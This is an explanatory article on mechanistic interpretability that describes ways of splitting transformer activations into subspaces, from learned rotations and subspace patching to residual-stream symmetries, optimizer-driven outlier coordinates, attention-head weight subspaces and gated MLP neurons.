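# Learned and fixed ways of splitting neural network activations into interpretable subspaces

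## What does it mean to split an activation space into subspaces?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, represents text as vectors (ordered lists of numbers). The vector it computes at one layer for one token (a word or a fragment of a word) is an activation, and all the vectors that could occur there form an activation space. A single activation carries many kinds of information, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, need a way to separate this information. One way is to split the activation space into subspaces, which are smaller spaces at right angles to one another that together make up the whole. Ideally, each subspace carries one kind of information.

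Huang and Hahn (2025) show what a successful split might look like in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They examined the activation for a single token, "a", at one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. One subspace held the token itself, another the earlier word "under", another the position in the text (around 118), and another the topic, which was licences and permission. They had to learn this split from data, but some splits are already built into the network, such as dividing a vector of 768 numbers into its individual entries. Much of the research is about whether such fixed splits are good enough.

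### The vector spaces of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a common test object for this work, partly because researchers have already traced several of its internal mechanisms. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports that the model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons each, token vectors of 768 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the network adds a second vector for the token's position. The layers then process these vectors in turn, and an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

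Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each layer takes its input from a running vector through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back to the vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and say that a layer "reads from" it and "writes to" it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each token has its own residual stream, which researchers usually record at two places in a block, after the attention layer and after the MLP.

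Attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head multiplies the residual vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) gives the width of these matrices as the residual dimension divided by the number of heads, so each query, key and value has 768/12 = 64 numbers. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it to get a set of weights. It then uses those weights to average the value vectors, and multiplies the 64-number result by an output matrix to get back to 768 dimensions. Each head's contribution to the residual stream therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Concatenating the twelve heads' 64-number results also gives 768 numbers, but these are in a different space from the residual stream. The two spaces are often confused because they have the same size.

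The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each one individually, and maps the results back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is an MLP neuron. Each neuron also writes along a direction in the residual stream, but 3,072 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 768 dimensions. An orthogonal split of the neuron space therefore does not carry over to the residual stream.

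| Activation space | Where it lies | Size in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One vector per token, running through all layers | 768 |
| Query, key, value | One of each per head and token | 64 each |
| Head results, end to end | Inside each attention layer, before the output matrix | 12 × 64 = 768 |
| MLP neurons | Inside each MLP, after the nonlinearity | 3,072 |

### Directions, rotations and partitions

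A direction in an activation space is a vector *v* of length 1. The number *p* = *v*ᵀ*h*, found by multiplying *v* and an activation *h* entry by entry and adding the products, measures how far *h* extends along that direction. The vector *pv* is the projection of *h* onto the direction. A subspace consists of all the weighted sums of some set of directions. Two perpendicular directions give a plane, and 64 mutually perpendicular directions give a 64-dimensional subspace. The vectors at right angles to a subspace form its orthogonal complement, and any activation is the sum of its projections onto the subspace and the complement.

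An orthogonal matrix *R* is a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, so *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*. Multiplying *h* by *R* gives the projections of *h* onto those rows. This rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Multiplying the result by *R*ᵀ recovers *h*, so no information is lost.

Huang and Hahn define a partition as an orthogonal matrix *R* together with a list of block sizes *d*₁, …, *d*ₛ that add up to the full dimension. To apply it, one rotates the activation by *R* and cuts the rotated vector into consecutive blocks of those sizes. Each block corresponds to the subspace of the original space spanned by the matching rows of *R*. For example, one of their partitions of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream has one block of 128 dimensions, two of 96, four of 64 and six of 32.

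If *R* is the identity matrix, the blocks are runs of the original coordinates, such as entries 1 to 128 and 129 to 224. Studying neurons one at a time is the same case in the 3,072-dimensional space, with every block of size 1. A random rotation is another choice of *R* that does not depend on the data. Under this definition, comparing a learned split with a fixed one means comparing two choices of *R* for the same list of block sizes. Huang and Hahn built their identity and random baselines this way.

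Two different matrices can describe the same partition, because rotating the rows of *R* within one block changes the coordinates inside that subspace but not the subspace itself. A partition into blocks of 64 dimensions therefore does not show which individual directions inside a block have a meaning. Using any partition also means assuming that the subspaces are perpendicular, do not overlap and stay the same for all inputs, but a trained network's activations need not have this structure.

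### Features and superposition

Researchers usually decide what each subspace should contain by starting from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ and the activation is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on the given input. In older word-embedding models, for instance, researchers obtained a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

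If all the feature directions were perpendicular, 768 dimensions would hold at most 768 features, and some rotation would put each on its own coordinate. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which makes the features interfere with each other. If two directions have a dot product of 0.1, a feature of strength 1 on one of them adds 0.1 to the reading on the other. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, features seldom occurred together and so seldom interfered, and the network also stored some of the others, in directions that were no longer perpendicular.

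Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron or coordinate responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. As Neel Nanda explains in his glossary of the field, quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the features may instead lie along perpendicular directions that differ from the standard ones. In that case, the right *R* can give each feature its own block. If the features are in superposition, no *R* can do this, because there are more features than there can be blocks.

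A partition can still be useful under superposition if the right features share a block. Huang and Hahn argue that mutually exclusive features can share a subspace with little interference. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, so the directions for all possible previous tokens can be crowded into one subspace. Features that often occur together need separate, perpendicular subspaces. On this view, a block is like a variable in a computer program, and the directions inside it are like the values the variable can take.

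A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions do not partition the space. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that the components such methods find match human-interpretable concepts in many cases, though they call the methods imperfect.

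### Measuring how much the parts share

If each part carries its own kind of information, knowing one part should tell little about the others. Information theory makes this precise through entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two independent fair coins together have 2. The mutual information between two variables is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*),

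where *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the pair. It equals the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Correlation is a weaker test, because it only detects linear relationships.

Total correlation extends the idea to any number of parts. It is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

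*C* = *H*(*X*₁) + … + *H*(*X*ₛ) − *H*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₛ).

Checking that every pair of variables is independent is not enough to establish that the total correlation is zero. For example, suppose two fair coins are flipped independently and a third variable records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, yet any two determine the third. The separate entropies sum to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

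An orthogonal matrix *R* doesn't stretch or squeeze the space, so rotating an activation leaves the entropy of the whole unchanged. Only the entropies of the separate parts depend on *R*, so any rotation that lowers their sum lowers the total correlation by the same amount. Huang and Hahn use this fact to motivate neighbor distance minimization (NDM), their method for learning a partition without labels. However, merging two blocks can never raise the total correlation, and a single block containing all 768 dimensions has a total correlation of zero even though it separates nothing. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the block sizes fixed.

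### Subspace patching

Statistical independence between parts of an activation doesn't show whether the network uses a given part, so researchers test this by intervening on the activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the basic technique, activation patching, with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers run the model on that sentence and save the activation of some component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the same component's activation with the saved one. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

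Subspace patching overwrites only one part of the activation. Let *h*_base be the activation from the run under study and *h*_source the activation from the other input, both at the same layer and token position. To patch block *s*:

1. Rotate both activations, to get *Rh*_base and *Rh*_source.
2. Replace block *s* of *Rh*_base with block *s* of *Rh*_source.
3. Multiply the mixed vector by *R*ᵀ to rotate it back, and let the network finish its computation from there.

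Writing *R*ₛ for the rows of *R* that belong to block *s*, all this amounts to a single formula:

*h*_patched = *h*_base + *R*ₛᵀ*R*ₛ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

When the block is a single direction *v*, the formula reduces to adding (*p*_source − *p*_base)*v* to the base activation, where *p*_source and *p*_base are the projections of the source and base activations onto *v*. The component orthogonal to *v* does not change.

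The researcher then measures how much the output changed, for example in the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, and patching one block changes the output while patching the others barely does, that block probably carries the information about that difference. However, Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the expected change by activating a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally, so a successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally relies on the subspace.

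### Two variables in two coordinates

A very small example shows all of these ideas at work. Suppose a network has to store two independent variables *a* and *b*, each equal to +1 or −1 with even odds. It has two coordinates for the purpose and stores

*h*₁ = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *h*₂ = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

Only four activations can occur, each with probability 1/4:

| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
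| +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The product *h*₁*h*₂ is zero in every row and both coordinates average zero, so they are uncorrelated, but they are far from independent. Each coordinate is zero half the time and takes the values √2 and −√2 a quarter of the time each, so its entropy is ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits. The pair has four equally likely states, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. This shared bit is whether *a* and *b* are equal, which either coordinate alone determines because exactly one of them is zero in each row of the table.

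Now rotate the plane counterclockwise by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

*r*₁ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2 = *b* and *r*₂ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 = *a*.

Each has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair still has 2, so the mutual information drops to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. There is no superposition here, because the two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space. The mutual information was above zero before only because the given coordinates were not aligned with the features.

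Patching shows the same problem. Suppose the base input has *a* = *b* = +1 and the source input has *a* = *b* = −1. Patching *h*₁ turns (√2, 0) into (−√2, 0) and flips both variables, while patching *h*₂ has no effect. A researcher working in these coordinates could conclude that *h*₁ stores both variables and *h*₂ stores neither. Patching *r*₂, however, flips only *a*. If the source instead has *a* = −1 and *b* = +1, patching *h*₁ produces the point (0, 0). No input produces this point, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network normally works.

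*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case to motivate learning the rotation. Its example network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates them by 20 degrees into two hidden units, and outputs "true" if the sum of the units exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The network makes no mistakes. Suppose we assume that the first hidden unit stores the first input, and we patch that unit's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The assumption predicts "true", but the units then hold 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to less than 1.8, so the output stays "false". If we rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees before patching, every such patch gives the predicted output. At 20 degrees each hidden unit takes four distinct values, so either unit alone reveals both inputs,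 and the two share 2 bits if the four input pairs are equally likely. A smaller angle therefore does not mean that the coordinates share less. The shared information jumps this abruptly only in noise-free examples; in noisy activations the dependence changes gradually with the angle.

In both examples, the variables are known in advance, and a line of algebra gives the correct angle. In a language model, the variables are not known in advance. The model's given coordinates are enough if something in the architecture or training ties features to them, and the function that an MLP applies to each neuron separately may do this. Otherwise, someone has to find the rotation, and the search is large because an orthogonal matrix for 768 dimensions has 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 free parameters. Having so many free parameters also makes it easier to fit a structure that the network does not use. A split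 chosen without looking at the activations avoids this risk.

The network's own components are not a reliable guide to how to split its activation space either. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The factors occupy perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, but the attention heads that update them need not be divided in the same way. This raises the question of when a network's existing divisions are enough and when a rotation has to be learned.

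## Do the residual stream and the attention heads come with meaningful divisions?

The simplest fixed split of GPT-2 Small's residual stream divides its 768 coordinates into blocks without first changing the basis. These blocks are meaningful only if something ties particular information to particular coordinates. The architecture doesn't do this, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights around it gives a network that computes exactly the same function.

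### How the weights absorb a rotation

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square value before a layer reads it. Choose any orthogonal matrix *R* and change the weights as follows:

- Replace each embedding vector *e* with *Re*.
- Replace each matrix *W*_out that writes to the stream with *RW*_out, and its bias *b* with *Rb*.
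- Replace each matrix *W*_in that reads from the stream, including the unembedding matrix, with *W*_in*R*ᵀ.

The new network then matches the old one layer by layer:

1. Where the old network has the vector *h*, the new one has *Rh*.
2. RMSNorm divides both vectors by the same number, because a rotation preserves length.
3. The next layer multiplies the normalized vector by *W*_in*R*ᵀ. Since *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, the rotation cancels, and the layer gets the same queries, keys and values (or the same neuron inputs) as before.
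4. The layer adds *Rz* to the stream where the old layer added *z*, which gives *Rh* + *Rz* = *R*(*h* + *z*).
5. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix cancels the rotation in the same way, and every token gets the same score.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which does more than RMSNorm. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale and adds a learned offset. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving LayerNorm's linear steps into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, so the matrices that write to the stream can do it in advance, and the matrices that read from the stream can absorb the scales. This leaves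 plain RMSNorm, so the proof applies. The same method removes the per-coordinate scales that many versions of RMSNorm have.

The coordinates inside each attention head can also be rotated without changing the output. A head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, which stay the same if both are rotated together, and the output matrix can cancel a rotation of the values. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a transformer block can absorb a rotation of the residual stream and a separate one inside its attention layer at the same time. However, a rotation that mixed two heads would change the output, because each head computes its own attention weights. The architecture therefore divides the heads' results into twelve blocks of 64 coordinates, but the coordinates within each block are arbitrary. For MLP neurons, the same proof allows only reordering, because the nonlinearity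 acts on each neuron separately.

### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimizer

The symmetry shows that the coordinates of the residual stream need not be special, but training could still make them so. Researchers call a basis privileged if something distinguishes its axes from arbitrary directions. Tim Dettmers had observed that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a large batch of text.

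To avoid depending on a threshold, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For numbers *x* with mean μ, it is the average of (*x* − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (*x* − μ)². They treated the 1,280 entries of one activation as a sample. If every feature had a random direction, the entries would follow a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations. The test can't rule out a privileged basis, because the kurtosis can be 3 even when one exists.

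They then ruled out two explanations. The outliers persisted when they trained a model with a normalization that has no preferred coordinates. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible, they rotated a trained model as described above, and its loss barely changed. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one at each place. Both learned as well as a normal model, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was about 3. In the coordinates that the layers use for their computation, however, the heavy tails reappeared in the first model and nearly disappeared in the second. The outliers therefore seem to form when all layers store their weights in the same coordinates, and the network performs just as well without them.

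This left Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights), as the most likely cause. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring the sign and the learning rate, plain gradient descent takes the step (3, 1), while Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size and gives (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again takes the step (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), whereas gradient descent would still give (3, 1). Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that the squaring causes this dependence on the coordinates, and that only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates leave Adam's behavior unchanged. Singh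 also trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside each head. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

Caples and Neuhaus ran the direct test that Elhage and colleagues had not run. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. However, SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

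Adam is only part of the explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) varied the optimizer and the normalization separately in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They included a version of Adam that rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices, computes its averages in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. All the models in the table use RMSNorm and a modified attention function that lets a head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

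| Optimizer | Learned scales in RMSNorm | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | A single one | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | A single one | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Adam on rotated gradients | A single one | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Adam on rotated gradients | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

Rotating Adam's gradients removes the outliers with almost no downside when there is a single scale, but the outliers return when each coordinate has its own scale. The per-coordinate scales therefore affect which solution training reaches, even though they don't change which functions the network can compute. Removing these scales wasn't enough to eliminate the outliers for Elhage and colleagues because they were still using ordinary Adam.

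Adam seems to benefit from the standard coordinates somewhere in the network. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating GPT-2's entire parameter space slows its training by 16%. That rotation mixes all the weights, including those of different MLP neurons, but rotating only the residual stream did no harm in the experiments above.

This doesn't show that the outlier coordinates mean anything. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are large whatever the text, and suspect that they don't correspond to any feature of the input. We can learn little about a particular text from a value that is always large. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with outlier coordinates, so some of these coordinates may carry information. Even then, the 60 outliers make up less than 5% of the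 residual stream's 1,280 coordinates.

### The same model trained from different seeds

If training tied information to particular coordinates, models that differ only in their random seed might store the same information in the same coordinates, or at least do so after the coordinates are reordered. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine publicly available versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

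McCann recorded two models' activations on the same text at the same point in the network, then subtracted each model's average activation. This gives a matrix *A*₁ for the first model and *A*₂ for the second, with one row per token. The orthogonal Procrustes method then finds the orthogonal matrix *R* that makes *A*₂*R* as close as possible to *A*₁. The exact solution is *R* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *A*₂ᵀ*A*₁.

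If the models used the same coordinates, the fitted rotation *R* would be close to the identity matrix *I*. For a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, the squared distance from *I* is 1024 − 2 tr(*R*), where the trace tr(*R*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so its distance from *I* is about √1024 = 32. The average distance over 56 comparisons was 31.99. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations also followed the distribution expected of random ones.

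These two tests can't rule out a reordering of the coordinates, because shifting every coordinate by one place also gives a trace of zero and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann's distance from *R* to the best-matching reordering is therefore more useful for judging coordinate blocks. It was 29.6, only about 7% less than the distance to the identity, and searching over reorderings reduces the distance by about as much for a random matrix. General agreement on coordinates would affect such averages, though a few shared outlier coordinates would hardly change them.

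To test whether the rotation captures something real, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Without the rotation, mean scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and were negative from the third layer onward. With it, they rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

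This large recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In a smaller transformer trained on bracket sequences, McCann's autoencoders also reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. A good score after rotation may therefore mostly reflect similar covariances in the models' activations. A stricter test is whether each autoencoder feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation on this test from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it recovered only part of the match.

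Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the models differing by a random rotation. Before any rotation was applied, dictionary directions from separately trained autoencoders matched across seeds with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers, whereas unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The autoencoders may have started from similar weights, which would produce such a match without any agreement between the models. The Procrustes method also always returns a full rotation, and noise determines much of that rotation in directions where two models share little. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the models use different coordinates than that they are the same up to a rotation.

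Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found similar freedom in the choice of axes in models of GPT-2 Small's size. After two models trained from different seeds were aligned by their unembedding directions, their middle layers represented concepts along axes about 90 degrees apart. Oskin could also choose the axes in advance by adding a training term that penalized correlations between the middle layers' activations along the axes of a randomly drawn basis. The trained models used that basis without losing quality. There is therefore no general reason to expect blocks of raw coordinates to be meaningful, though they are a reasonable baseline for patching tests.

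### Subspaces in the weights of attention heads

The subspaces that attention heads read from and write to are a better candidate for a meaningful division of the residual stream. A head's query, key and value matrices each read from their own 64-dimensional subspace, and its output matrix writes to a fourth. If we rotate the stream and adjust the weights to match, these subspaces rotate too, and the angles between them stay the same. We can find the subspaces from the weights alone.

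The attention heads' subspaces don't partition the residual stream, however. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, each with a 64-dimensional subspace, so the subspaces would need 9,216 dimensions to be mutually perpendicular. The residual stream has only 768, which is enough for the twelve heads of one layer but not for the heads of all twelve layers.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much the weight subspaces of two heads overlap. Let the columns of *U* and *U*′ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared entries of *U*ᵀ*U*′, which equals the sum of cos²θ over the 64 principal angles between the subspaces. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 64 for identical ones, and 10 for subspaces that share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular.

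For random subspaces, the expected overlap is 64²/768 ≈ 5.33, with a standard deviation of only about 0.11. No arrangement of the heads could make the average overlap much lower. The projection matrices of 144 subspaces have a total trace of 9,216, so the squared entries of their sum must add up to at least 9,216²/768 = 110,592. Subtracting each subspace's overlap with itself and dividing by the number of ordered pairs leaves an average overlap of at least 4.92.

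Some overlap is unavoidable, so what matters is which heads overlap more than chance would predict. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied heads with known roles in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. They found large overlaps between heads that pass information to each other, such as between the outputs of heads that attend to the previous token and the keys of induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. They also ranked pairs of heads by overlap to test whether this picked out the 36 heads with known roles. The projection kernel reached an average precision-recall score of 0.395, against 0.265 for an older measure that gives more weight to the strongest directions. Some other pairings, such as value subspaces with output subspaces, were close to random.

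The overlaps help trace which heads communicate, but they don't show what a subspace means. To find out, Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for the vocabulary tokens whose unembedding vectors lie most within each head's output subspace. One late head's list contained many political words and another's consisted of personal pronouns, while the early heads were hard to interpret. When they checked which tokens the heads made more likely on ordinary web text, they found no meaningful pattern. Their analysis leaves out the MLPs and covers only models with fewer than a billion parameters. In many newer models, several heads share the same keys and values, so the idea of one set of subspaces per head doesn't fit them well.

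Singular vectors offer a finer division. The product of a head's output and value matrices, *W*_O*W*_V, describes everything the head can copy from one token's stream to another's. Its singular value decomposition writes this product as

σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄*u*₆₄*v*₆₄ᵀ.

Each term takes the stream's component along *v*ᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along *u*ᵢ. The *u*ᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the *v*ᵢ, so the decomposition splits both of the head's subspaces into single directions. In GPT-2 Medium, many of the leading directions match recognizable groups of words.

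These directions are only well defined if the singular values differ. If σ₁ = σ₂, rotating *u*₁ and *u*₂ within their plane, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves the matrix unchanged. If the values are merely close, a small change in the weights can mix the directions, and only the plane they span is stable. A large singular value shows that the head amplifies a direction strongly, but not that the direction carries a single kind of information.

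### A split anchored on the predicted token

The unembedding matrix provides another reference that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It has one direction for each vocabulary token, and a token's score is the dot product of that direction with the final normalized activation. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, builds a four-part split around the direction of the token that the model is about to predict:

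- P is the projection of the activation onto that direction.
- D is the part of the remainder along the few directions in which a set of prompts differ most, which PCA finds.
- S is the part along the next few such directions.
- F is everything that is left.

The P direction changes with the predicted token, so this isn't a partition with a single matrix *R*. D and S depend on the chosen prompts, which means the split isn't entirely fixed in advance. The order of the last three parts also results from the construction, because D takes the largest differences between prompts first.

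Guda applied the split to eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On short questions with one-token answers, D had an effective dimension of about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models, and S had about 10.5. Neither clearly depended on the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. The prompts were 14 questions in 16 wordings each, so the models had few distinctions to make. On open-ended prompts, D's average effective dimension rose to 13.6. As Guda acknowledges, the effective dimension depends on what the prompts require the model to distinguish. Guda also reports that the predicted token's direction is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, with an average angle of about 84 degrees for the short questions. This is unremarkable, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or so of perpendicular.

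The interventions are more informative. When Guda disrupted D, the generated text changed immediately and the model often switched to a different kind of task. Disrupting S changed the text several tokens later and usually preserved the task. F is only weakly related to the next token's score, but the model still needed it at every step. The effects of disrupting D and S may differ partly because D contains more of the variation.

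Oskin's experiments give better evidence that the unembedding directions matter, because they include a matched control. In trained models of GPT-2 Small's size, Oskin rotated the heads' value vectors by 10 degrees towards the unembedding directions. This increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated value instead of an average across tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. So the harm comes from mixing the tokens' predictions, and keeping most of the computation away from the unembedding directions avoids it.

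The output directions are therefore a meaningful reference, but they divide very little of the space. In Guda's interventions, P, D and S together have at most 29 dimensions (1 + 12 + 16), so even in the narrowest model F is an undivided block of at least 2,851 of the 2,880 dimensions.

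## Can single neurons serve as a ready-made division?

Changing the neighbouring weights can compensate for a rotation of the residual stream, but not for a rotation of an MLP's hidden layer, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the inputs (1, −1) to two neurons into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A network with rotated neurons would therefore compute a different function.

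The neurons are therefore a privileged basis by design, whereas the outlier coordinates of the residual stream seem to be a by-product of training. A feature with a neuron to itself can pass through the nonlinearity without disturbing other features, which favors aligning features with neurons during training. But a network can spread one feature over many neurons or represent several features with one neuron, so only experiments can show whether neurons make a good division.

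### How a gated neuron works

A GPT-2 neuron reads one direction of the residual stream. Newer models such as OLMo, Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) notes, and these read two. In the common SwiGLU design, the neuron takes the normalized residual vector *x* and computes a gate value *g* = *w*_gateᵀ*x* and a second value *u* = *w*_upᵀ*x*. Its activation is

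*a* = SiLU(*g*) · *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e^(−*g*)).

The neuron then adds its activation *a* times a fixed vector, *w*_down, to the residual stream. SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. If *u* = 2, the activation is about 5.7 when *g* = 3 but only about −0.3 when *g* = −3, because the gate is nearly closed. If *g* = 3 and *u* = −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds a vector in the opposite direction.

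Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work out which inputs produce strong activations. When the gate is wide open, *a* is approximately

*gu* = ¼[(*u* + *g*)² − (*u* − *g*)²].

A strong positive activation therefore needs an input along *w*_up + *w*_gate, and a strong negative one needs an input along *w*_up − *w*_gate. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so one gated neuron can respond to two unrelated things and write opposite vectors for them. Most recent studies therefore treat a neuron's positive and negative activations, sometimes called its poles, as separate units. Older studies that combined them could make a neuron look harder to interpret than it was.

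### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the neuron axes matter in image networks. For each unit in a layer, they compared the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "dog". They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two sets of regions, divided by their union, exceeded 0.04. They then rotated the layer's activations step by step towards a random orientation and counted the detectors again. The rotated activations contain the same information and support the same accuracy, because the next layer can undo the rotation. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell as the rotation grew, so the match with human concepts depended on the axes and not only on the space.

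Other results made neurons look less promising. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the best-known case, a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition could explain these results, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

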